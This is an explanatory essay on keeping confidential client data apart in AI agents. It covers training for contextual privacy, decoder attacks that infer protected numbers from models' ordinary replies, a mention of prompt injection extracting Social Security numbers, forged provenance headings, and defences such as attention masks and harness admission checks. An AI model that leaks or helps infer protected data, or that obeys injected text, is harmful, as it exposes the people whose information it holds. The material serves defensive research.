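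*It Takes Two* (2026), a paper from the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, offers the best evidence that training can do better than instructions. It begins with a precise goal. For a task T, let A be the information the task needs and D the information the model should not disclose. An ideal model π completes the task and satisfies

π( · | A, D, T ) = π( · | A, T ),

which means that adding D to the context leaves the probabilities of every possible response unchanged. This is essentially Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, turned from a rule about a system into a target for training a model.

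Training directly towards that equation made the model withhold too much. The paper's method, SELFCI, splits the goal in two:

1. The model reads examples whose facts already carry labels, and explains why each fact should or should not be disclosed.
2. One copy of the model receives the reasons for sharing, and another copy receives the reasons for withholding.
3. The model in training sees neither set of reasons. It adjusts the probability of each next word towards both copies at once.

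If the copies stay fixed, the combined target is proportional to

π_share^λ × π_withhold^(1−λ),

with λ set to 0.5. A word becomes likely only if both copies rate it reasonably likely. Training towards the sharing copy alone leaked too much, and training towards the withholding copy alone lost useful information.

CI-RL, an earlier method by Lan and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. The model tries out responses, and training strengthens the ones that score well. A response's score is the share of needed facts it includes minus the share of forbidden facts it includes. Because each response gets only one score, the model gets little indication of which fact was the mistake.

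The comparison used CIMemories and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. After 48 tasks with five runs each, the initial model had leaked about 26% of facts and the CI-RL version about 21%, while SELFCI stayed below 5%. On test examples like those used in training, SELFCI's score for withholding forbidden facts rose from 58% to 85%, and its score for including needed facts fell from 66% to 64%. The work used a single graphics processor.

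The gain was smaller when the model had to act through tools. On PrivacyLens, a set of scenarios in which agents send emails and messages, the same model's leakage rate fell only from 57% to 47%. The evaluation included no adversarial instructions and covered only final responses, not reasoning traces, tool calls or saved memories, all of which matter in an agent. The starting rate of 26% is far below the 69% that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured for a larger model from the Qwen-3 family, so figures from the two papers shouldn't be compared.

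Training a model for privacy doesn't guarantee good results on a new test. *PiSAs* tested PrivacyAlign-Nemotron-4B, another small model trained for contextual privacy. It surfaced 76% of inappropriate facts, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers think the likely reason is the model's small size.

Later training can also undo what the model has learned. Goel and colleagues generated 3,000 office-assistant requests and gave each one two equally useful answers. In the first, the assistant used whatever emails and files it judged relevant. In the second, it asked the user before using them. Neither set of answers contained a privacy violation. On average, models trained on the first set lost 70% of their original accuracy on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. Those trained on the second lost less than 1.5%.

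Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets did less damage. Conversations about emotional situations reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24% in two models, and customer-support conversations by 17% to 19%. Grade-school mathematics problems had almost no effect. The problem also appeared after training on code that printed internal variables for debugging. An analysis of a model's internal activity suggests that fine-tuning damages the model's representation of privacy norms more easily than the features it needs for the task.

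The consultancy could cause this without noticing if it fine-tuned its agent on Ana's and Ben's best client conversations. Every example would be a proper disclosure to the right client, yet the model might learn to use any information in its context. The experiment used older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain. The second version of the data shows that fine-tuning can preserve privacy if the examples show careful handling of access. But a firm that relies on an in-context boundary still has to repeat its privacy tests after every round of training, including rounds its supplier carries out.

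### How small error rates add up

Suppose training eventually brings the error rate down to 1% per task. If errors are independent, the chance of a clean task is 0.99, the chance of two clean tasks is 0.99², and so on. For an error rate p and N tasks,

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01 and N = 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th task.

| Error rate per task | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 tasks |
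|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real errors aren't independent. In CIMemories, GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of facts when each task was run once. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each run, five runs would have leaked 1 − 0.904⁵, or 40%. The measured figure was 25%, which suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others rarely do. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one violation, but it doesn't change the expected number. At a violation rate of 1% per task, 200 tasks a week produce two violations on average, whether they are spread out or come from one type of request.

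Only tasks with forbidden data in the context count towards N, which is a good reason to keep joint sessions rare. The firm would need an error rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of any violation over 10,000 such tasks below 1%. Testing can't easily establish a rate that low, because it would take about three million test tasks without a failure to show it with 95% confidence, again assuming independence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300.

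### Whether a probabilistic judgement can serve as a boundary

There is a good case that better training will make in-context boundaries adequate for some uses. SELFCI cut a small model's violations on one benchmark to about a fifth, with modest drawbacks. Some decisions also need judgement however the builder divides the data, such as which of Birch's figures belong in a slide for its board. A model that judges this well is more useful than one that sees too little to write the slide. Firms already accept imperfect judgement from people. Pia knows both clients' plans, and only her discretion keeps her from telling one client about the other's. If a model erred less often than a careful employee, it would be odd for a firm to reject it for work it would give the employee.

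Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue against relying on a model to keep scopes apart, because a security boundary has to hold against someone who is trying to cross it. A model reads its whole context as one stretch of text, so any marker showing where a passage came from is itself text that an attacker can also write. Databases once had the same weakness, because attackers could type commands into fields meant for data. Developers solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels rather than training the database to recognise suspicious input.

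Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if a system separates commands from data using only the content of the text and the model's own computation, some attacker-written text will make it treat data as a command with non-zero probability. They only sketch the proof, and "non-zero" is a weak conclusion, since a model that samples its output gives some tiny probability to almost any response. The argument matters in practice because an attacker can try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works. The average error rate on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate an attacker will achieve.

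The theorem also concerns commands and data, and doesn't directly cover a cooperative model that mentions Birch's price cut by mistake. The reasoning does apply to scopes when an attacker can write into the context. A document could include a false heading that presents Birch's plans as public market data, and the model would have no reliable way to check it. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training lowers the rate of successful attacks, and that fixed rules enforced by software can't prevent harm from actions the rules allow, such as an authorised user sending a damaging email.

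The choice therefore depends on who might exploit an error and how much harm one error would do. In Ben's sessions, a well-trained model can reasonably choose which of Birch's figures go into the board's slide, because Ben checks the slide before it goes out and a poor choice is embarrassing but usually fixable. Ana, however, can rephrase her question about the price cut as often as she likes, and Birch can't make her forget the answer, so the firm should keep that plan out of her context altogether.

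## What a context reveals when the model discloses nothing

The tests described so far count a leak only when a message states a forbidden fact. But a model calculates every word from its whole context, so a fact it never mentions can still affect what it writes. Birch's price cut might change the length of an answer to Ana, the examples in it or how often the agent advises her to wait. Someone who knows how the model behaves with and without the fact can use those differences to infer whether the fact is in its context.

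### Refusal and noninterference

A refusal can disclose the secret. In the 895 adversarial trials that *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes, models with a protected value in their context put it into the final answer 52 times. In 27 of those cases, the model quoted the value while declining the request.

Noninterference is a much stronger property than nondisclosure because it requires the probability of every possible response to stay the same when only the protected data changes. A model can refuse every direct question about that data and still violate noninterference if the data changes the probabilities of its responses to an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe.

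Even a small difference matters if the reader can ask repeatedly. Suppose the agent advises Ana to delay her launch in 60% of fresh sessions when Birch's plan is in the context, and in 50% when it isn't. She learns almost nothing from one answer. But if she collects 400 answers and concludes that a plan exists when more than 55% of them advise delay, she will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

### A secret in the missing digits

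An agent can give a secret away by never mentioning it. In a simplified case, an agent holds the digit 7 and is instructed never to reveal it. It obeys so strictly that it never writes a 7, so when someone asks for random digits, it picks evenly among the other nine.

Any one innocent digit is absent from a list of 40 with probability (8/9)^40. There are nine innocent digits, so the expected number of them missing from the list is

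9 × (8/9)^40 ≈ 0.08.

In at least 92% of such lists, 7 is the only digit missing, so the reader learns the secret even though the agent never wrote it. A list of 20 digits would leave more doubt, because on average about 0.85 digits other than 7 would also be missing.

Inferring a longer secret takes far more text. The reader needs about 700 random numbers to reach the same certainty about a two-digit secret, and about 117,000 for a four-digit secret. An attacker can reduce the amount of text needed by working out one digit at a time, for example by asking for numbers that begin with the digits already known.

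A filter that blocks every reply containing the secret would create the same gap. The agent in this example would be safe if it wrote 7 as often as any other digit, but a judge that searches the text for the secret would then count some harmless lists as leaks.

### The inference game

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether real models leave traces like these. They describe the attack as a game:

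1. Before the game, the attacker writes contexts containing secrets of their own choosing, sends them to the public model and learns how its replies vary with the secret.
2. A challenger picks a context that the attacker can't see.
3. The attacker sends a number of permitted prompts and reads the replies. The attacker sees only the text, as any user would.
4. The attacker answers a yes-or-no question about the hidden context, such as "Is the first digit 7?"

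In symbols, the challenger draws a context c, and φ(c) is the true answer to the question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In each of k rounds, the attacker chooses a prompt pᵢ and receives a reply rᵢ drawn from M(pᵢ, c), the probabilities of all the model's possible replies to that prompt in that context. The attacker then makes a guess b′ and wins if b′ = φ(c). The strategy is to choose the answer b that makes the observed replies most likely:

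P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b).

If the model satisfies noninterference for the data in question, this product is the same for both answers, and the replies are no help.

Nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models as decoders. A decoder reads the target model's replies and gives a probability for each possible digit of the secret.

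They measure what remains unknown after the attack as channel entropy. Let sⱼ be the true digit at position j and qⱼ(sⱼ) the probability the decoder gave it. For a secret of N digits,

channel entropy = the sum over positions j = 1 to N of the average of −log₂ qⱼ(sⱼ),

where the average runs over secrets kept aside for testing. A decoder that gives every digit a probability of one tenth scores log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per position. A perfect decoder scores 0. Lower values therefore mean more leakage, and a score above the no-leakage level means that the decoder was confidently wrong. The measure depends on the decoder, so a better attack might find more.

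### What the attack recovered

Fairoze and colleagues collected replies from eight proprietary models in April 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave each model a random number and told it never to reveal the number, hint at it or encode it. They first asked for the number directly, with prompts ranging from a plain question to an order to ignore all previous instructions. No model disclosed it in any of the 160 requests.

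They then sent ordinary tasks from 18 templates, such as listing random numbers, writing a recipe or making up sports statistics. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each prompt.

| Length of secret | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Complete recovery from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Complete recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
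| 4 digits | 82% of whole secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

For two-digit secrets, channel entropy fell from 6.64 bits to 0.54 bits on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same decoders, trained on shuffled secrets as a control, beat chance by at most 0.02.

The table shows the best combination of prompt and decoder for each model, so a less prepared attacker would recover less. During training, the decoder had seen every two-digit test value but almost none of the four-digit ones. The two-digit setup is realistic, since an attacker can try all 100 values in advance. For four-digit secrets, the best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 used each recovered digit to choose the next prompt, which raised the success rate from 44% to 82%. The same approach did worse than fixed prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 23% against 44%.

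A second experiment is closer to the consultancy's situation. Fairoze and colleagues took one user profile and a set of writing tasks from CIMemories, the benchmark of ordinary messages, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 stored memories. A decoder read each message and guessed whether a given memory had been in the context. The researchers scored it by its advantage:

advantage = share of present memories it detects − share of absent memories it wrongly reports.

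The trained decoder reached an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked only for memories stated in the text and 0 for random guessing. In one email about changes in productivity, both models detected a memory about taking leave to attend court, because the email mentioned it. Only the decoder detected that the context also contained a memory about reading two books on adoption, which the email didn't mention.

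With an advantage of 0.319, the decoder is still often wrong. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. If a memory is as likely to be present as absent, two out of three of the decoder's positive guesses are right. When held to the text-only judge's false-report rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14% of the memories that were present, while the judge detected 8%.

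In a separate test, prompt injection extracted whole Social Security numbers from personal-assistant agents running on two of the models.

### Why guarding a value can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leakage of numbers to suppression, a model's habit of avoiding a value it must protect. For an N-digit secret, they measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^(−N),

where P(secret) is the share of the secret among all the N-digit numbers the model writes. The score is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would. The agent that never wrote a 7 had a score of 1.

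One experiment supports this explanation well. The researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect one of them. Their decoder recovered 38% of the protected two-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but recovered the other numbers at about the 1% rate expected by chance. The models also wrote the protected number less often than the others, so the instruction to protect it made it easier to find.

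Comparing models gives weaker evidence. Across all eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, so sorting the models by either measure gives nearly the same order. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that barely do. Among three leaky models, the correlation was 0.50, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in such a small group. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 even though it suppressed less (0.63 against 0.69).

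The wording of the secrecy instruction also affected how much of a secret could be recovered. The researchers trained a decoder for each model on replies given under a standard instruction, then tested it on replies given under other wordings, including a long formal policy, a bare "keep it private" and a memory file with a general confidentiality note. The table shows the share of individual digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

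| Model | Formal policy | Standard | Bare request | Memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

On Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most emphatic instruction made the secret easiest to recover. The figures on the right may be low partly because the researchers didn't retrain the decoders for each wording. The lack of retraining can't explain why recovery rose under the formal policy, which was also new to the decoders. The test used only ten secrets that the decoders hadn't seen, so small differences between cells mean little.

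A gentler instruction may replace this subtle leak with an obvious one, because stricter instructions reduced plain disclosures in CIMemories.

Suppression doesn't explain everything, either. The memory experiment used the same instructions for every random selection, so those instructions couldn't have singled out the adoption books. That memory apparently influenced the email in some other way.

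The researchers also suggest that leakage grows with capability. In OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model available at several stages of training, channel entropy fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 after the final stage. They also compared a public ranking of proprietary models with how varied the models' numbers are, but this evidence is more fragile because the relationship loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out.

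### How far the attack reaches

The attacker has to know which model produced the replies and be able to send it many prompts beforehand. At list prices, the 200,000 queries needed to prepare the four-digit attack on Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $5,000, but the attacker could then use the decoder against anyone whose agent runs on that model. The attacker also has to know the secret's length, and the deployment has to mark a particular value as protected. When the researchers moved the secret into a memory file among many other numbers, recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

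Most of the successful prompts were requests for lists of numbers. Open-ended writing and multi-turn conversations revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, but single digits did leak from more natural requests. The researchers sampled 178 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and removed every digit from the replies before analysing them. In 80 test cases with Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the secret digit 61% of the time from a numerical summary of each reply's meaning. With GPT-5.4, they recovered it 41% of the time from reply length alone.

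The attack did no better than chance against two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, when secrets had four or more digits, but it recovered 99% of single digits from Grok 4.1 Fast. The memory test covered only one profile and one model, too little to estimate how often such inferences would succeed for other users.

Several of these models are also no longer current. xAI retired the identifiers for both Grok models on 15 May 2026. Anthropic has since released successors to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI has released later models than GPT-5.4, including GPT-6 Astra. The April measurements don't show whether those successors leak more or less.

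For the consultancy, the digit results matter most if the agent holds passwords, account numbers or a bid price with an explicit order to protect it. Birch's plan is ordinary text among many files, so the memory test is the better comparison. Ana also needs to learn only whether a price cut is coming, which is one bit of information.

### What a remedy inside the model would need

Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the model's outputs approximately independent of the protected value. For a short code, developers could train the model to write every possible code equally often. For free text, the training target is less clear, because nobody can list all the plans Birch might have had.

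One group of designs gives the model better information about where text came from. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the internal representation of text marked as data, so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Its score measures how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, and two clients' files would both count as data. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) labels text by origin and adds a learned adjustment to the model's attention. If s is the attention score between two pieces of text and b is the adjustment, the weight is proportional to

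e^(s + b).

A strongly negative b makes that weight tiny, but no finite value makes it zero, so some influence remains. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) likewise argues that delimiters and soft segment markers don't enforce separation. Its theorem doesn't cover hard masks, which forbid the connection altogether.

Per-scope permissions inside a model have a similar weakness. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adjusts a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads. The method averages the activations for each department's sample questions into an anchor. When a new question looks risky, it pushes that question's activations towards the anchor for the user's department and away from those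 of other departments. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of impersonation attacks from about 90% to between 8% and 10%.

Zhang and colleagues measured violations by looking for restricted terms in the replies. They didn't test whether replies change when the protected data changes. Steering a model away from a subject could conceivably create the kind of avoidance that a decoder exploits.

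*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee, because the private parts of the model don't run at all without permission. Other systems, surveyed in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), train a separate add-on for each role or body of data. Both approaches control access only to knowledge stored in the model's weights, so they don't restrict a client file that the harness has put in the context.

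Training can target invariance more directly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to give answers that don't depend on irrelevant facts about the user. It compares answers by the scores a separate model gives them and deliberately allows harmless differences in wording, so two answers can earn the same score even if their wording depends on the hidden fact. SELFCI's training target was closer to noninterference, but its tests counted facts disclosed in the text.

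### Limiting the influence of protected text

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much protected data may change the outputs. Let D and D′ be contexts with and without that data. A method A satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the method satisfies noninterference. Larger values allow more influence.

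Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply this to paraphrasing documents. Their method runs the model both with and without the sensitive words and obtains two sets of probabilities for the next word. It then mixes them, giving the version with the sensitive words as much weight as a preset limit allows:

p = λ × p_with + (1 − λ) × p_without.

The DP-Fusion paper tested its method on court judgments with Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct. The attacker knew the model and the rest of the document, and had to choose the missing names, codes or dates from five candidates. When the model paraphrased the document with only an instruction to protect privacy, the attacker chose correctly in up to 63% of cases. DP-Fusion lowered this to between 26% and 29%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

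The formal guarantee was much weaker than those results suggest. The values of ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even at 16 the factor e^ε is about nine million. Deleting the sensitive words was nearly as effective, since the attacker was then correct in about 28% of cases. At its loosest setting, DP-Fusion retained somewhat more information than deletion did, and a language-model judge preferred its paraphrases to those made after deletion 56% of the time.

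The method protects only words that someone has marked as sensitive, and it must run the model one extra time for each separately protected group. *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that an earlier method for generating text with differential privacy needed at least 100 times the computation of ordinary generation. *DP-MIND* (2026) finds that existing methods haven't systematically solved the problems of scale and usefulness for contexts of a million tokens (words or parts of words), a limitation that matters for an agent that reads whole client folders.

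### Cutting the connection altogether

A hard mask sets the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) assigns every token a trust level and uses such a mask to restrict which levels' tokens can attend to each other. Gupta claims noninterference, meaning that outputs stay the same when protected text changes, and reports no successful attacks in two sets of 100 and 246 prompts. But failed attacks don't prove noninterference.

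The paper's mathematics also needs correcting. Its theorem requires that low-trust text not influence high-trust text, but the printed formula allows that influence and blocks the reverse. Gupta also leaves separation within a single trust level to future work. Arden's and Birch's files would normally have the same trust level, so the mask wouldn't keep them apart.

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) provides the direct test that the other designs lack. Its span veto marks a stretch of text and prevents every token outside it from attending to any token inside, throughout the model. The proof that no outside token depends on the span's content goes layer by layer. At the start, each outside token depends only on itself. Outside tokens combine information only with one another, so if none depends on the span's content at one layer, none can at the next. For models that also pass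 information along through a running state, the software recalculates that state as if the span were absent.

He checked the result on ten models with between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters. When he replaced the marked text with other text of the same length, every activation outside it stayed identical to the last bit. Ordinary models answered all eight test questions whose answers were in the marked text, and with the veto they answered none.

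The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The length and position of the marked text must stay fixed, since either can reveal something. Padding every span to a standard length closes this gap.
- The calculations must be deterministic and unaffected by other requests running at the same time.
- Servers often save calculations for reuse. They must not reuse any that the model made while the span was visible.
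- Nobody who writes the confidential text may be able to forge the marker that ends the span.

A model trained to imitate the veto doesn't have the veto's guarantee. The imitations Russinovich tested were at least 14 times less sensitive to the marked text than the original models, but their outputs still varied with that text in every document.

The veto is the only one of these designs shown to produce outputs that don't vary with the protected text, and it does this by making the text unusable. Russinovich suggests using it as an ethical wall for assistants in law and finance, though he hasn't evaluated such a deployment. It would suit a document that has to stay intact for human readers while the model uses different parts for different requests. He notes that deleting the text is simpler if trusted software can do it beforehand.

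Neither method is enough on its own for Pia's joint session. She wants the agent to use Birch's files when advising her, then write a note to Ana that doesn't depend on them. The harness could hide the files while the model writes the note, but any draft or summary the model wrote after reading them would still be visible and could contain the same information. The harness would have to hide all of that text too, or start the note in a context that has never contained Birch's files.

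## Keeping forbidden data out of a context

The surest way to stop Birch's plan from influencing Ana's answers is to build her context without it. The harness does this with an admission check, which tests every item before the harness calls the model. The check has to cover everything that can enter a context, including files, search results, stored memories and earlier messages.

### The check, step by step

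Suppose Ana and Pia share a channel with the agent and ask it for a market outlook. The harness then does the following:

1. It identifies the viewers, meaning everyone who will see the reply. It takes their names from authenticated metadata, such as login sessions and the channel's member list. It ignores claims in the text, such as "Ben is happy for Ana to see this".
2. It searches its stores for items relevant to the request.
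3. It compares each item's reader set with the viewers and drops the item if even one viewer is missing from the set.
4. It assembles the context from the standing instructions, the request and the remaining items.
5. It saves an exact copy of the text it is about to send, with the source and reader set of each item.

None of these steps involves the model. An auditor can check the saved copy to find out whether a forbidden fact reached the model, without having to interpret the model's reply. The copy includes any confidential text that was in the context, so it needs the same protection as the files.

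### The audience rule

Liu, who proposed tagging each memory with the people present when the agent recorded it, gives a precise rule for step 3. Item m may enter conversation C only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m).

Every member of V(C), the set of current viewers, must already have belonged to Aud(m), the item's audience. For client files, the consultancy can use the reader set from the contract as Aud(m).

| Item | Audience | Pia alone | Pia with Ana | All three |
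|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson in the methods library | Ana, Ben, Pia | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| Arden's pricing | Ana, Pia | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| Birch's price cut | Ben, Pia | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |
| Pia's plan to take Ben off the Birch account | Pia | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |

Everyone present is then allowed to read every item in the context, so the agent can reply to the whole conversation. When Pia is alone, the rule keeps nothing out, and a note she asks the agent to send to Ana still needs a separate check.

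C is a single turn of the conversation, so the harness applies the rule again at each turn. If Ben joins Pia and Ana halfway through, the harness has to replace the existing context, which contains Arden's pricing, with a new one that leaves out the pricing and any earlier message or draft that repeats it.

Liu derives four properties from the rule:

- **Confinement.** An item never enters a conversation that includes someone outside its audience.
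- **Recall across channels.** If V(C₁) ⊆ V(C₂), then C₁ admits everything that C₂ admits. Pia can therefore recall in private what she and Ana discussed in their channel.
- **Fallback to public data.** If the metadata is missing or inconsistent, the harness assumes that all participants are viewers. Only items whose audience is everyone can then enter.
- **Containment of planted text.** The harness sets an item's audience from the membership of the conversation it came from, whatever the item says. Text planted in a conversation between Ben and Pia can mislead them later, but it can't reach Ana.

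The fallback is safe only if "everyone" includes anyone who could be present. If the firm counts only its three employees, the methods library counts as public, and the agent could use it in front of a client who has joined the call.

Containment also covers notes that the agent writes. A new note gets the audience V(C), which is a subset of the audience of every item in the context, so nobody excluded from one of those items can read the note. If the system can't establish who was present, it doesn't store the note.

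Liu designed the rule for a personal agent whose owner belongs to every audience. The consultancy has no such owner, since Ana and Ben may tell the agent something without Pia in the audience. The proofs of the four properties don't depend on an owner, so the rule still works there.

### What the 79 scenarios test

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including private facts under pressure in shared channels, contradictory evidence about who was present and planted text. The system admitted all the permitted items and none of the forbidden ones into a context, and it fell back to public data in all 16 scenarios that required it. A comparison version without the check admitted the forbidden items in every scenario, because Liu had built the scenarios so that it would.

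The zero follows from the rule, because step 3 compares two sets and a forbidden item can't pass if the labels are correct and the code compares them correctly. The scenarios therefore test the implementation and don't measure how often attacks would succeed against the rule. A programmer might have left a route into the context without a check or lost a label when storing an item.

For that purpose, covering every route matters more than running many scenarios. Liu also audited every route by which memory could enter a prompt. The memory came from a buffer of recent messages, a store of summaries and a knowledge graph (a database of people and things and the links between them). The audit covered the graph, but Liu did not place test data in it for the scenarios.

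Liu leaves forged metadata and outdated labels to future work, and assumes that the messaging system names the participants correctly. If Ana moves off the Arden account and nobody updates the reader set, the check will continue to allow Arden's files into her sessions, and every test will still pass.

### Summaries and forbidden files

Some items combine information meant for different audiences. The knowledge graph in Liu's system keeps a summary for each person or thing, drawn from many conversations, but doesn't record which conversation each sentence came from. At the consultancy, the summary for "spring pricing" might draw on both Arden's and Birch's files. The harness can't check such a summary fact by fact, so Liu's system withholds it from everyone except the owner. Ana then can't see the part about Arden, even though she is allowed to read it.

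The harness also needs a response for when Ana asks for a file she isn't allowed to see. "Access denied" would confirm that a file called "Birch March pricing" exists, which would reveal nearly all of the secret. Liu's system returns "not found" whether an item is absent or forbidden.

That response can mislead honest users. If Ana mistypes the name of a file she is allowed to read, she gets the same answer as she would for a forbidden file, so she can't tell whether to correct the name or request access. The agent might also read "not found" and confidently state that Birch has no pricing plan. It is safer to answer "nothing available in this conversation" in both cases and name someone who handles access requests.

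### Where to put the filter

The harness can apply the reader sets before it searches, after it searches or after the model has replied.

Filtering before retrieval restricts the search to permitted items, so forbidden text never leaves the store. Many agents use vector search, which represents texts as lists of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Amazon Web Services' *Agentic memory best practices* recommends filtering by user before finding the closest matches, and doing both in a single operation.

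PraisonAI's *RAG Scoping & Filtering*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, shows a process that searches first and then filters the results. This can leave too few results. Suppose a store holds ten relevant documents about Arden and twenty about Birch, and the search returns the five closest matches. If four of those concern Birch, the filter removes them and Ana gets one document, although nine others about Arden would have passed. The shortfall can also reveal that documents she isn't allowed to see match her search. If Ana usually gets five results and a search for "March price cut" returns one, she may guess that the filter removed the rest.

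Liu's system filters summaries before retrieval and graph results afterwards, dropping any item whose audience it can't verify. For direct lookups in the graph, the lookup function does the check itself, so the calling code doesn't have to.

Missing filters are easy to overlook in testing. If Ben's test data is unrelated to Ana's query, the search won't return it even without a filter. *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, therefore recommends testing with other people's records that would rank highly for the query.

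Redacting the output is the weakest of the three methods for this purpose, because the model has already read the forbidden text. A redaction filter can delete the sentence about Birch's price cut and still let through the advice to wait until April. If another company runs the model, that company has also received the text. Redaction is still useful in Pia's joint sessions, where there is a legitimate reason for the confidential data to be in the context.

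### How current products separate data

Chat products mostly separate data by account and then by project. A ChatGPT project groups related chats, files and instructions, and OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two memory settings for it. Under one of them, project-only memory, a chat can draw on other chats in the same project but not on the user's saved memories or on chats outside the project. Chats outside the project also can't draw on the chats inside it.

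With default memory, whether a project chat can draw on conversations outside its project depends on the subscription. On Enterprise and Edu plans it can't, though the user's saved memories remain available. On other plans, including Business, it can, and those conversations include ones in other projects that don't use project-only memory. If Pia had one of these other plans and kept a private project for each client at the default setting, her Arden chats could draw on her Birch chats.

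Shared projects always use project-only memory and exclude each member's personal memories. But new members can see the project's existing chats and files. Under Liu's rule, the agent would not use those chats and files in a conversation that included the new member.

According to Anthropic, Claude uses a project's memory and the user's memory from chats outside projects when working in that project, but not memory from other projects. With memory turned on, it can also use the project's memory in chats outside projects. A fact could in principle pass from Pia's Birch project into an ordinary chat, and from there into her Arden project. This resembles the indirect leak that Brewer and Nash found between company datasets. Turning off "Use account memory" in a project keeps its memory fully separate.

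OpenAI took a simpler approach to conversations with several people, promising in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) that the product would never share personal memory with anyone in the chat. One user complained in a *Feature Request* on the company's forum about having to keep repeating the same context. Liu's rule would have admitted memories that everyone in the group already shared. OpenAI began retiring group chats in July 2026, saying it wanted to simplify the product.

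### Memory services for developers

Developers who build their own agents often use a memory service, which separates data by identifiers that the developer supplies. Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory* describes tagging each write and query with identifiers for the user, agent, app and session. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mem0 keeps all these memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters, so the separation depends on every query using the right filter.

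A strict filter can also return nothing if a record is missing one identifier. To diagnose this, Mem0's *Entity Partitioning Playbook* uses a looser query that accepts a match on any one identifier. Leaving that query in place could mix users' data.

Cloudflare's *Namespaces and profiles* describes a stronger separation, where each user, team or tenant can have a profile with its own memories and search indexes. Ben's records aren't in Ana's profile, so a search there doesn't have to filter them out, but the code could still open the wrong profile.

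Weaviate's *Scopes* isolates memories by user only for topics the developer has marked as user-scoped. The whole project shares the other topics, which suit lessons about how to do a task. A shared lesson may contain a client's secret, which is also the weakness of the consultancy's methods library.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to partition memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, whichever boundaries matter for the work. AWS's memory service stores items under namespaces, which resemble folder paths and include the user's or session's identifier. A separate access policy limits which namespaces each agent may open, so it can still deny the request if the agent's code constructs the wrong path.

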